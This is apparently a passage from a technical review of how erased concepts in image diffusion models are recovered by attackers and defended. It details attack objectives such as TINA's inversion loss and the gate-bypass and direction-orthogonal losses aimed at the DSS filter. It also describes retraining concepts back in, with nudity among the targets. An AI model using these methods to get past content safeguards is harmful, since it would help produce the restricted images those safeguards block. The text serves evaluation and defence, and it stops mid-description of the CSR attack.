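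Li and colleagues tested IVO on eight erasure methods and found that it recovered concepts more effectively than the attacks they compared it with. Developers still design new methods around the narrower goal of robustness to prompts. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept covers a cluster of related words, so an edit aimed at one word leaves the others usable. Their method, also called AEGIS, searches for an embedding near the middle of the cluster and trains the denoiser to steer away from it. It penalizes changes to the weights to protect other images, but drops any part of that penalty's update that would undo the erasure.

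AEGIS reports that adding a searched target of this kind to a version of AdvUnlearn cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 64.79% to 5.63%.

We can infer little from that result about how AEGIS would fare against IVO, which leaves the prompt unchanged. A high success rate for IVO wouldn't by itself show that an erased model had retained the concept, because IVO starts from the latent of a picture that contains it. A useful comparison would be to run the same model from z₀ without optimisation. If that recovered the concept nearly as often, most of IVO's success would be due to the reference picture.

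Li and colleagues recognize that an attack can reach a high success rate by fooling the judge, so they also require the output to match the prompt, measured by CLIP score. This check can't detect when the reference picture supplied the concept, because a parachute copied from that picture also matches the prompt.

### How much each input supplies

The size of an input gives a rough idea of how much information it could carry. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing one token from the vocabulary conveys at most 16 bits, so three added tokens convey fewer than 50. A learned token is a vector of 768 numbers. A latent has 16,384 numbers, enough to hold an entire picture, since the model stores pictures as latents.

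| Input | What it brings besides the word "church" | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Extra noise | Nothing about churches | An ordinary noisy sampler with as many tries |
| Searched prompt | A few existing tokens | Random text with as many tries |
| Learned token | A vector fitted to pictures of churches | The same search on a model that never learned churches |
| Head start | A rough layout by a model that can draw churches | The same layout, finished by a model that never learned churches |
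| Masked picture | The visible part of a church | The same picture with the gap left grey |
| Inverted latent, IVO or RECALL | A latent derived from, or able to encode, a whole picture | The same procedure on a model that never learned churches |

An input's size is only a rough guide to how much it tells the model, since random noise fills a latent without describing anything, but ordering the inputs by size still helps in interpreting the scores. When ESD-x produces an erased concept from its name and some extra noise, the knowledge must have come from the model, so a rate of 30.7% is serious. A rate of 94.9% from an inverted latent is weaker evidence that the model kept the concept, because the latent may already contain the picture. Gradient ascent's 3.2% after a 10-step head start is better evidence of removal than its 0.6% under a plain prompt, because the model usually failed to produce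 the concept even with help.

Picture-like inputs still matter for security because editing and personalization tools routinely accept them, as Weng and colleagues point out. A user who uploads a few photographs of a celebrity and gets new scenes has defeated the erasure, while one who uploads a photograph of a church and gets the same photograph back has gained nothing. A test for such a service should therefore check the output for the concept and also compare it with the reference picture. Weng and colleagues treat the close match between their recovered images and the references as a sign of quality, but a model that simply returned its input would also produce a close match.

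### Defences built around the new attacks

Developers have already begun to defend against latent attacks. Weng and colleagues paired their benchmark with IRECE. Partway through denoising, IRECE uses the attention maps to find the region of the latent linked to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. With inverted latents and an empty prompt, this cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

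However, the benchmark builds its latents without running IRECE, so the attack does not adapt to the defence. Bafna and colleagues tested their image-compression defence in a similar way, using adversarial examples made for the classifier without compression. An adaptive attack would search for latents that still produce the concept despite the noise, averaging over many random draws as EOT does. Alternatively, it could search for latents that keep the concept out of the attention map until after the replacement step.

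CeFlune, which Li and colleagues present alongside IVO, edits the model's weights. It records how each linear module in the denoiser responds during generation, once with a prompt for the concept, such as "parachute", and once with an empty prompt. It then selects the modules whose two records do not significantly correlate and trains them to respond to "parachute" as they originally responded to the empty prompt. Other losses steer the noise prediction away from parachutes and limit unrelated changes. IVO and four other attacks had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against any other erasure method in the comparison.

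CeFlune does not train on IVO's latents, so IVO is a fairer test of CeFlune than Concept Inversion is of STEREO. But IVO is not an independent test, because the same team designed both the attack and the defence, and used the attack to motivate the defence. A developer who can check every design choice against an attack may fit the method to that attack even without training on it.

IVO would become a fixed test, or replayed attack, if later researchers reused its old latents on a new model. Running a fresh search on each model is better, but this generic optimised attack still doesn't use what the tester knows about the defence. An adaptive search against CeFlune would add a term for the selected modules and look for a latent that still produces a parachute while keeping those modules' responses near the empty-prompt level. If that search also fails, testers should try an input that played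 no part in the method's development, such as the 10-step head start in STEREO's case.

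## Inversion attacks that also succeed on an untrained network

A weak attack makes an erased model look safer than it is, but other attacks can make it look less safe. A tester may take a picture of a church as proof that erasure failed, even though the attack could produce one from a network that never learned what churches look like. The inverted latents in M-ErasureBench had already given reason to suspect this. In 2026, one research team published a stronger attack of this kind, and five months later the team showed that the attack also works on a network with random weights.

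### Redrawing a picture without text

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINA* that erasure methods mostly cut the link between a word and a picture, and that the visual knowledge may survive. Their attack therefore uses an empty prompt and searches for initial noise from which the erased model reproduces a chosen picture of the concept. The pictures come from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

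Write z₀ for the latent of the finished picture and z₅₀ for the initial noise. Under the standard deterministic sampler, neighbouring latents satisfy

zₜ = A · zₜ₋₁ + B · ε(zₜ)

Here ε(zₜ) is the erased model's noise prediction without a prompt, and A and B are known numbers that depend only on the step. The attacker knows zₜ₋₁ and wants zₜ, which appears on both sides. Ordinary inversion gets around this by using the prediction for zₜ₋₁ instead, and the small errors build up over 50 steps. TINA starts from that estimate and takes 25 gradient steps to reduce

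loss = ‖A · zₜ₋₁ + B · ε(zₜ) − zₜ‖²

before moving to the next t. The extra work matters. With the tench erased by ESD, TINA succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 46% for a version with too few gradient steps.

For Van Gogh's style, TINA succeeded 70.0% of the time on AdvUnlearn and 44.0% on STEREO, compared with 2.0% and 0.0% for UnlearnDiffAtk. For nudity, TINA's rates were 78.87% and 80.99%. Xiang and colleagues call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists". They acknowledge that STEREO partly resisted the style attack, and that failed attempts reproduced the composition without the brushwork. But they interpret the 44.0% success rate as evidence that a substantial part of the knowledge remained.

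### Why a useless network can redraw a church

There is reason to doubt this, because if the search solves the equation exactly at every step, running the sampler forwards returns the original picture, whatever the network predicts.

If a network always predicts zero, each inversion step only multiplies the latent by A. Since A is slightly below 1, the final "noise" is a faint copy of the church. Generation divides by the same factors and restores the church at full strength, with no contribution from the network.

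In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the TINA attack on a denoiser with random weights, using 50 target pictures for Van Gogh's style and 50 for Taylor Swift. The style classifier accepted 60% of the Van Gogh outputs, and a celebrity detector identified Swift in 88% of the Swift outputs. Even ordinary inversion without text reached 48% and 86%.

So TINA did better on an untrained network (60%) than on STEREO (44%). Unless the two papers' settings differ in some important way, the STEREO result is no evidence that the model kept Van Gogh's style. The 70% on AdvUnlearn is little more evidence, since it is five pictures in 50 above the untrained network.

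### A condition on the latents

Xiang and colleagues looked for a sign that would separate a genuine reconstruction from a spurious one, and found it in the size of the latents. They define a latent's energy as the sum of its squared values. When a developer trains a diffusion model, each noisy latent is a mixture of a picture and random noise, with expected energy

expected energy = a · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − a) · D

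where D is the number of values in the latent, 16,384 here, and a falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. Energy should therefore rise during inversion, because the latent of a clean picture normally has less energy than pure noise. It did so in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the untrained network it fell, as it would in the network that always predicts zero.

TINA+ adds a penalty for latents with far too little energy:

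score = (energy − expected energy) / standard deviation

penalty = max(0, −score − 10)²

The penalty has a lenient threshold: it applies only when the energy is more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. Suppose the picture's latent has an energy of 10,000 (an invented figure) and a is 0.5. The expected energy is then 5,000 + 8,192 = 13,192, with a standard deviation of about 135, so the penalty applies below roughly 11,840. The network that always predicts zero would have an energy of 5,000, about 61 standard deviations too low.

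TINA+ also skips the first five inversion steps, where tiny errors have a large effect on the score, and starts instead from the picture's latent with random noise added. This change alone cut the untrained network's success rates to 28% for Van Gogh and 60% for Swift. Adding the energy penalty cut both to zero.

| Concept | Network | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | AdvUnlearn | 2.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
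| Van Gogh's style | STEREO | 0.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | Untrained | – | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Nudity | AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 78.87% | 92.37% |
| Nudity | STEREO | 25.35% | 80.99% | 97.46% |
| Taylor Swift | STEREO | 0.0% | – | 94.0% |
| Taylor Swift | Untrained | – | 88.0% | 0.0% |

The success rates on erased models mostly hold up under the new condition. The rate for nudity rises, but this may be partly because the target pictures differ, since the percentages are consistent with a set of 142 for TINA and 118 for TINA+. The attack also works on PixArt, a different kind of generator that uses a transformer as its denoiser. After ESD removed parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered 42 out of 50.

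This is an improvement, and the team deserves credit for publishing a result that undercut its earlier paper. TINA+ shows that the erased models do something an untrained network cannot do under the same conditions, but not that they are using knowledge of Van Gogh or Taylor Swift.

The main problem is that energy measures only the overall size of a latent. A denoiser trained on millions of pictures, none of them of Swift, would probably keep its latents at a normal size, and it might reproduce a photograph of her using general facial features learned in training. The penalty would not detect this. Neither paper tests such a model.

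Xiang and colleagues also designed the penalty around the way the untrained network failed, so that network is no longer an independent check, much as Concept Inversion is no longer an independent test of STEREO. They report the untrained network's results for only two concepts, and neither is nudity or an object, the categories where the attack gets some of its highest scores.

AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, so an attack with an empty prompt runs on an almost unedited model. Its TINA+ scores therefore roughly show what the attack achieves when the denoiser still has the concept, a comparison the papers don't draw attention to. STEREO scored 22 percentage points lower than AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh and 8 to 14 points lower for the four objects tested, though not for nudity, so its edit evidently affected the denoiser. But STEREO also damages unrelated concepts, so finding out whether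 the drop has anything to do with the erased ones would require running TINA+ on unrelated pictures.

### Earlier attempts to rule out false recoveries

In 2023, Pham and colleagues asked whether a token learned by Concept Inversion could produce something the model had never learned. If it could, even a model trained on perfectly filtered data would fail the test.

The first test used four film characters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A search of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of web images, found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The learned tokens worked much worse for the two rare characters. The comparison is rough, because some characters may be harder to draw, and a model that can draw Spider-Man can already draw much of Spider-Man 2099.

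Their other check was better controlled. They trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one on every digit except zero, then tried to learn a token for zero on each. The token worked worse on the model trained without zeros.

Both checks are evidence against the view that a learned token can carry any concept into any model. But a "worse" result could still include some false recoveries, and Pham and colleagues show example pictures without success rates. So nobody knows how much of the 60.1% recovery of objects from ESD, for example, would have happened without stored knowledge. The checks also don't apply to TINA, because a latent can carry far more information than a learned token.

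In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted pictures of six concepts on models edited by nine erasure methods, using captions as prompts. They then checked whether the recovered latents resembled noise that the model might ordinarily start from. They reasoned that a model has in effect forgotten a picture if it can produce that picture only from very unusual noise.

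They measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which for a latent of this size is

NLL = ½‖z‖² + 15,056

so it is the energy again, in different units. Ordinary random noise averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower value means a higher likelihood, but lower is not always better. An all-zero latent has the highest likelihood of all and produces a poor picture. A test that demanded only a likely starting point would therefore pass the faint copy of a church that the network predicting zero leaves behind.

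Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far a set of recovered latents lies from ordinary noise in either direction. They then divide by the same distance for everyday pictures from COCO:

relative distance = distance for the erased concept / distance for everyday pictures

A large value would mean the erased concept had become unusually hard to reach. For churches, the value was 2.00 for ESD and 2.02 for AdvUnlearn, and a detector recognized the church in 96% of the redrawn pictures for both methods. They conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts.

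The unedited model, however, had a relative distance of 2.06 and the same 96% detection rate. For the tench, the relative distance was about 0.5 for most of the erased models and for the unedited one. The paper suggests that values below 1 indicate that the model has not forgotten the concept, but here they seem to reflect the pictures used.

These results could mean that the edits left the models' knowledge of churches intact, or that inversion works on any competent denoiser, whether or not it knows about churches. The paper doesn't test a model that never learned the concept, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

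A small experiment by Rusanovsky and colleagues comes close to testing this. They cut a picture of a church into 8×8 patches, shuffled them, inverted the shuffled image on a model with churches erased, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. If inversion could reproduce any image, the church should have returned, but the classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The recovered noise was also less typical. Its negative log-likelihood was 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average, compared with 23,050 for the intact church, about two below.

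So inversion has limits, but this evidence comes from one picture, and a shuffled church is much stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar building. The reassembled picture also kept about 90% of its CLIP similarity to the word "church". The researchers find it worrying that the model handled such an odd picture as well as it did.

### From a recovered picture to stored knowledge

To get from "the attack produced a church" to "the erased model still knows about churches", a tester has to establish four things:

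1. The picture really shows a church.
2. The network did some of the work, so the input didn't simply carry the picture through.
3. That work depended on having learned about churches, beyond a general ability to clean up noisy pictures.
4. The knowledge was in the erased model, and the attack didn't borrow it from the original.

TINA probably meets the requirement about the picture, since its search never uses the classifier's score. But TINA also succeeds on an untrained network, so its success doesn't show that the network contributed to the result. TINA+ largely fixes this, but doesn't establish whether the network's contribution required knowledge of the concept. Borrowing is more of a concern for other tests, such as those that use a head start from the original model.

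Lu and colleagues give a mathematical sketch of why extra noise can bring an erased concept back. They assume that traces of the concept remain and conclude that noise then has some chance of revealing them. A tester has to make the reverse inference, from the recovered picture to the traces, and so needs to know how often the same procedure succeeds when there are no traces.

A positive control is a run that should succeed if the attack works, such as the same attack on the original model. If the attack fails there, its failure on an erased model is uninformative. A negative control runs the attack on a model that never learned the concept, where it should fail. If it often succeeds there, success on an erased model is only weak evidence that the concept remains.

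| Comparison model | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Can the attack recover the concept when the model has it? | No information about false recoveries |
| Untrained network | Can the input and the search produce the picture by themselves? | Lacks the general visual knowledge that may be enough to redraw unfamiliar things |
| Model retrained without the concept | Is general visual knowledge enough? | Expensive, and a few churches may slip through the filter |

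The right negative control for a removal claim is the model retrained without the concept, because that is what perfect erasure would produce. An untrained network is still worth testing as a minimum check, since it takes almost no effort and exposes attacks like TINA.

Retraining Stable Diffusion for every erased concept is unrealistic, but two substitutes need less compute. Testers can train pairs of small models with and without a concept, as Pham and colleagues did with zeros, and report the attack's success rate on each. They can also run the attack on the original model with pictures of something that didn't exist when its training data were collected, such as a newly designed vehicle. If inversion reproduces the new vehicle as well as it reproduces an erased garbage truck, then reproducing the truck is weak evidence that the model retained the concept.

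Another useful check is to keep the model and replace the input with a dummy. Shi and colleagues did this with signals from the original model, which they add to an erased model's activations. Across 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, these signals restored the concept 40% of the time on average, compared with 4% for signals for the wrong concept and 2% for random signals. The original model produced the concept 89% of the time. The comparison shows that the content of the signal matters, but it doesn't show how much the erased model itself retained.

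Their follow-up tests show how much a control can change the reading of a result. On FLUX, a newer generator, the signal for a springer spaniel succeeded in 11 of 48 images, but random signals succeeded in 8. They also fixed the signal for cats in advance and tried it on newly generated images from Unified Concept Editing. It succeeded in only 7 of 48, far below the 76% in their main experiment, but random signals never succeeded.

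An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of comparison model matters. Suppose testers run an inversion attack with 100 pictures of churches on four models:

| Model | Churches recovered (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Erased | 72 |
| Retrained without churches | 65 |
| Untrained | 5 |

Compared with the untrained network, the erased model seems to have kept most of its knowledge. Its score is (72 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 79%, of the way from the untrained network's score to the original model's. Measured from the retrained model's score instead, the figure is (72 − 65) / (90 − 65), or 28%. Even 28% may be too high, because with 100 independent pictures per model, the seven-point gap between the erased and retrained models has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Testing every model on the same pictures and comparing the results picture by picture would usually give a more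 precise estimate.

If the retrained model had instead produced only 10 churches, the same attack producing the same 72 on the erased model would be strong evidence that the erased model still retained information about what a church looks like.

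## A defence paper that designed attacks on its own method

Controls like these stop an attack from making an erased model look worse than it is. Developers testing their own method are more likely to make it look better than it is, because every successful attack weakens their paper. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless designed three attacks on their own defence, Dynamic Semantic Steering (DSS), and reported which part of it failed. DSS works at inference time and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

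### The gate and the correction

DSS needs some preparation for each concept. For cats, a language model writes 256 descriptions, and the text encoder turns them into a cloud of embeddings. DSS starts at the densest point of the cloud and moves outward until the density barely changes. It then picks the nearest captions from a collection of everyday photographs, leaving out any that mention cats. These captions, called anchors, describe similar but permitted things, such as a pet dog with a collar. DSS steers toward them when it needs to avoid generating a cat.

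During generation, a gate checks at four denoising steps whether a cat is taking shape. It reads the signal in a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser and gives it a score. The threshold lies halfway between the two groups of prepared texts:

threshold = (highest anchor score + lowest cat-description score) / 2

If the anchors score at most 0.3 and the cat descriptions at least 0.7, the gate fires above 0.5. Below that, DSS leaves generation unchanged.

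When the gate fires, DSS corrects both the text embedding and the cross-attention signal. Write f for the current signal, S for the average signal from the cat descriptions, and B for a blend of the anchors' signals that gives more weight to anchors resembling the user's prompt. Then

corrected f = f + a(B − S)

a = (f − B)·(S − B) / [(1 + λ)‖S − B‖²]

The dot in the second formula is a dot product, so *a* measures how far the signal has moved from the anchors toward "cat". A larger *λ* makes the correction gentler.

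Suppose a signal is two numbers, with S = (4, 0), B = (0, 0) and λ = 0.5. A prompt that produces f = (3, 2) gives a = 12 / (1.5 × 16) = 0.5, and the corrected signal is (1, 2). The correction reduces the first number, which separates cats from the anchors, from 3 to 1 and leaves the second, which might represent the background or the lighting, unchanged.

Changing only one direction protects the rest of the picture, but an attacker can look for prompts that avoid that direction. If some prompt can produce a cat from the signal (0, 3), a is zero and the correction does nothing, even if the gate fires.

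### An attacker who cannot switch it off

The attacker in this study knows the generator, the DSS algorithm, the gate's scoring rule and threshold, and the rules for choosing anchors and computing the correction. The attacker may send any number of prompts and optimise either their words or their embeddings, but can't turn DSS off or alter the weights, the threshold, the anchors or the signals inside the model.

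Gong and colleagues call this a gray-box threat model. It describes an online service reasonably well and is much more precise than the claim in ESD's abstract. But the strongest attacks use gradients, so the attacker needs a working copy of the whole system. Someone who has that copy for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has the undefended generator, and so has little reason to attack the service. The results make more sense as a stress test for a service with private weights, where a real attacker would probably have less access than the attacker in the test.

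### Replayed and regenerated prompts

Gong and colleagues first tested DSS and earlier defences on the same lists of prompts. They ran Ring-A-Bell's search once and gave the resulting prompts to every defence. They also used 1,000 prompts published with MMA-Diffusion and 200 source prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack on safety filters. They used the SneakyPrompt prompts as a fixed set, without running the attack.

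They then ran searches separately against each defence. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk started from the 100 I2P prompts that most often produced the target content, and SneakyPrompt started from its 200 source prompts. Finally, they ran the attacks designed for DSS.

These are the results for sexual content:

| Test | ESD | DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| P4D, searched afresh | 66.5% | 13.0% |
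| UnlearnDiffAtk, searched afresh | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Strongest attack designed for DSS | – | 25.5% |

When UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts that defeat ESD, it succeeds more than seven times as often as the replayed prompts. The success rate against DSS rises by about the same factor, from 2.5%. DSS remains the stronger defence under both attacks, but the 2.5% figure understates how often an attacker could succeed.

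The replayed prompts are also bad at distinguishing between good defences. MACE and Co-Erasing, two methods that edit weights, each scored 3.0% on them, half a percentage point from DSS. But the prompts can still be effective. With cars as the erased concept, Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 90.0% of the time on ESD and 3.5% on DSS.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of running a new search, because Ring-A-Bell differs from the other two attacks in both its method and its starting prompts. A cleaner experiment would take the prompts that P4D found for ESD, replay them on DSS, and compare the results with those from prompts that P4D found for DSS itself.

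The paper's abstract gives an average erasure rate of 91.0%, meaning that the concept appeared 91.0% less often than in the original model. None of these attacks affects that figure. The abstract mentions adversarial prompts, but the figure matches the average over nine concepts under ordinary prompts.

### One attack for each part

The three attacks build on UnlearnDiffAtk's prompt search but change its objective. Each new objective includes a target term, which rewards prompts whose finished image scores high on the concept detector.

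The gate-bypass attack also tries to keep the gate from firing:

loss = target term + β · max(0, gate score − threshold + margin)

With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, a prompt that scores 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.25β, and one that scores 0.45 receives none. The extra term is useful because the gate is either on or off. A small change to the prompt usually doesn't switch it, so the target term alone gives the search little information about how to turn it off. The gate's score varies more smoothly, so the search can lower it gradually.

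The direction-orthogonal attack accepts that the gate may fire and tries to make the correction useless:

loss = target term + β · (sum of cos² of the angle between f − B and B − S)

The sum covers the layers that DSS corrects, in both the text and attention pathways. In the two-number example, the signal (3, 2) has a cos² of 9/13, or about 0.69. The signal (0, 3) is at right angles to the correction, so its cos² is zero. The joint attack adds both penalties to the target term.

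Gong and colleagues split the failures into missed detections, where the concept appeared because the gate never fired, and correction failures, where the concept appeared even though the gate fired. The gate-bypass attack mainly increased missed detections, and the direction-orthogonal attack mainly increased correction failures, so each attack mainly affected the part it was designed to target.

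This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the total. Under the direction-orthogonal attack, the gate missed only 2.5% of cases on average, so a better gate would barely help.

The same attack shows how much the anchors contribute. Gong and colleagues replaced the prompt-dependent anchors with a single generic one and kept the gate, threshold, prompts and seeds the same. This version failed 84.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the full method. The split was available for Van Gogh's style and for the average over three concepts (sexual content, weapons and Van Gogh's style):

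| Concept | Anchors | Missed by gate | Correction failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Fixed | 2.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | Prompt-dependent | 2.0% | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| Average | Fixed | 2.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Average | Prompt-dependent | 2.5% | 26.5% | 29.0% |

With a fixed anchor, most of the evidence for the concept lay outside the direction that DSS corrects. Making the anchor depend on the prompt varies that direction, which makes it harder to avoid.

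The choice of anchors appears to matter much less in a test without an attacker. Gong and colleagues replaced some or all of the retrieved anchors with unrelated captions, and the failure rate rose only from 0.0% to 5.6% even when they replaced every one. They describe this as gradual degradation, which is fair for accidental faults, but nobody was searching for prompts that exploited the bad anchors. The 84.0% shows how badly a poor choice of anchor can fail when someone searches for such prompts.

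If erasure failed 25.5% of the time for sexual content and 18.0% for Van Gogh's style, an average of 29.0% means that it failed about 43% of the time for weapons. Ordinary prompts had already produced weapons 19.0% of the time.

### How much further the attacks could go

The joint attack did best on Van Gogh's style, but on the other two concepts it was weaker than the direction-orthogonal attack alone. A well-tuned joint attack should do at least as well as the direction-orthogonal one, because setting the weight of the gate penalty to zero makes the two attacks identical.

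Gong and colleagues point out that all the attacks used the same number of steps and restarts as UnlearnDiffAtk. This equal budget makes the comparison between attacks fair, but a loss with more terms may take longer to optimise, so the results may not show how strong each attack can be.

The joint loss may also be too strict. To produce a cat, a prompt only has to evade the gate or survive the correction, because DSS makes no correction when the gate stays off. Suppose one prompt evades the gate completely but has a direction penalty of 0.7, while another has gate and direction penalties of 0.2 each. If the penalties outweigh the target term, the search ranks the second prompt higher, even though the gate catches it and the first one works. Tramèr and colleagues found similarly inconsistent losses in attacks on classifiers. Penalising only the smaller of the two penalty terms would avoid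 the problem.

The paper also doesn't report the share of test items broken by at least one attack. For sexual content, P4D succeeded on 13.0% of items, UnlearnDiffAtk on 19.5% and the direction-orthogonal attack on 25.5%. If all three were tested on the same items, together they broke between 25.5% and 58.0% of them. The paper's own attacks used the same prompts and seeds, so combining their results would have required no new images.

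It is also uncertain whether the designed attack was better than the generic one on sexual content. The percentages come in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 images per test. The six-point gap between 19.5% and 25.5% would then be 12 images, and its standard error would be about four percentage points if the samples were independent.

The designed attacks could make DSS look worse than it is, because their target term uses the same detector that later judges the pictures. The search may therefore find some pictures that the detector wrongly flags as containing the concept. Gong and colleagues also ran the finished prompts on the undefended generator. This is a useful positive control for how strongly the prompts elicit the concept, but the detector could make the same mistake there.

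Some attacks remain untested. The threat model allows the attacker to optimise embeddings, but none of the five published attacks learns an embedding from example pictures, as Concept Inversion does. AdvUnlearn looked strong against prompt attacks but weaker when someone tried this approach. The three designed attacks also don't target the schedule of steps at which the method intervenes. Gong and colleagues found that intervening at four steps worked almost as well as intervening at every step, but the failure rate in that test was already close to zero. An attacker might find a prompt that keeps the gate's score low at those four steps and lets the cat develop between them.

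### Adaptive knowledge without an adaptive attack

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) also reports results against an "adaptive adversary", but uses the term in a different sense. Its method, TRuST, fine-tunes only the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the concept's name. It identifies these weights again after every update because the relevant set keeps changing.

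Mansi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the edited weights and the procedure that produced them. But they attack the erased model with P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, using the usual objectives and nothing specific to TRuST. These are generic optimised attacks, like those in the middle rows of the table for DSS. Mansi and colleagues use "adaptive" to describe what the attacker knows, while Gong and colleagues also use that knowledge to design the attack.

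When the erased concept was nudity, P4D succeeded 0.27% of the time against TRuST's stronger version, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 1.18% of the time. Both rates are far below those against DSS, but this doesn't show that TRuST is the better defence, because the two papers use different prompts and detectors.

These results may not even show how well TRuST resists prompts. MMA-Diffusion prompts, made without access to the erased model, succeeded 6.2% of the time, about five times as often as UnlearnDiffAtk with full access. The starting prompts differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a gap is one of the warning signs of a failing search. In another experiment in the same paper, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 4.9% of the time against the same version of TRuST at full numerical precision, about four times the headline rate.

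Mansi and colleagues switched off all 14 weights that they had linked to dogs in the original model, and it still drew dogs. They concluded that the information was spread across the network, which is why TRuST goes on to fine-tune the model. This finding is a good starting point for a designed attack, which could search for a prompt that produces a dog while depending as little as possible on the weights TRuST changed. Mansi and colleagues also assume that the text encoder is robust to perturbations, which a learned token would test directly.

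### Leaving the defence out

Like Safe Latent Diffusion, DSS has no effect when someone runs the same weights with ordinary code. This is why Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, reject inference-time guidance for openly released models. They are right about that setting, but the tests of DSS's gate and anchors still matter for a hosted service.

OPSD-Erase erases a concept by changing the model's weights. To erase cats, it has the model being trained generate a picture from noise, using a prompt for a cat. At each latent the model reaches, a frozen copy of the original predicts the next step for the same prompt with "dog" in place of "cat", and training moves the model toward that step. This addresses a weakness in methods that train on latents the finished model may never reach. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a vision-language model detected cats in none of the pictures from prompts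 like those used in training, and in 1% of the pictures from reworded prompts.

With sexual content erased, OPSD-Erase scored 1.99% on P4D prompts and 0.00% on UnlearnDiffAtk prompts. These scores are weaker evidence of resistance to attack than they appear, because Zheng and colleagues used the same prompt lists for every method and did not run either attack's search against OPSD-Erase. They say that the method offers no formal guarantee and leave adaptive attacks to future work. DSS scored 19.5% on UnlearnDiffAtk, but that figure comes from a fresh search, while OPSD-Erase's 0.00% comes from replayed prompts. DSS's 2.5% on replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts is the closer comparison.

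## Attackers who can change the released weights

All the attacks covered so far leave the erased model's weights unchanged. But anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and users of open generators routinely do, for example by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw their dog, their products or a style they like. A claim that a concept has been removed from public weights therefore has to hold both when users train the model on something else and when someone deliberately tries to train the concept back in.

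### Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures

An erased concept can return without anyone attacking the model. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on seemingly unrelated images can bring erased concepts back, which they call concept resurgence. Developers often update an existing model in small steps because retraining is expensive, so an update that adds something new could undo an earlier erasure.

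*Erased but Recoverable* measures the effect in models made by erasing guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods. The researchers taught each model to draw one particular dog, using four photographs and 200 training steps. They repeated this with three common tools: DreamBooth, which teaches a model a subject from a few pictures; LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights; and Custom Diffusion, which updates only a small part of the model.

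With ESD, DreamBooth training on dog images raised the rate at which ordinary prompts produced guns from 2% to 24%, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 20% to 51%. LoRA raised the rate for ordinary prompts only to 6%, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded 60% of the time. A developer who tested the LoRA model with ordinary prompts alone would have missed most of the damage to the erasure.

The dog photographs contain no guns, so the ability to draw guns must already have been in the erased model. This result is better evidence of incomplete removal than a high score from an inverted latent, because the latent itself may encode the picture.

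How much of an erased concept comes back varies a lot. For Van Gogh's style, DreamBooth raised ESD's rate from 2% to 8% and left Unified Concept Editing's at 2%. The rates come in steps of two percentage points, so each test probably used about 50 pictures, and ESD's rise would be about three of them.

The same paper proposes a defence, SHACE, based on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on several subjects and looked for heads whose outputs hardly changed. They left the 30 most stable heads in the cross-attention layers untouched during erasure because they expected that later fine-tuning tends to pull these heads back toward their original behaviour. The table gives the results for guns before and after DreamBooth.

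| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| SHACE, no heads protected | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| SHACE, 30 random heads protected | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| SHACE, 30 most stable heads protected | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

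Protecting some heads clearly helps, but the evidence for choosing the stable ones is weaker. Protecting random heads worked just as well on ordinary prompts. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the version with stable heads protected ended up much lower, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 6 points with stable heads protected and 8 with random ones.

A dog was also one of the five subjects the researchers used to find the stable heads, so their tests with a person, a vase and two other fine-tuning methods are fairer. SHACE's rate on ordinary prompts was 4% in each of these tests.

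### Training the concept back in

Someone who wants churches back has better options than training on dogs. Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, describe an attack, CSR, that uses the original model as a teacher:

1. Have the original model generate 40 pictures of churches, and compress them into latents.
2. Pick one latent and add noise to it.
3. Have the original model make two predictions for the noisy latent, one with the prompt "church" and one without a prompt.
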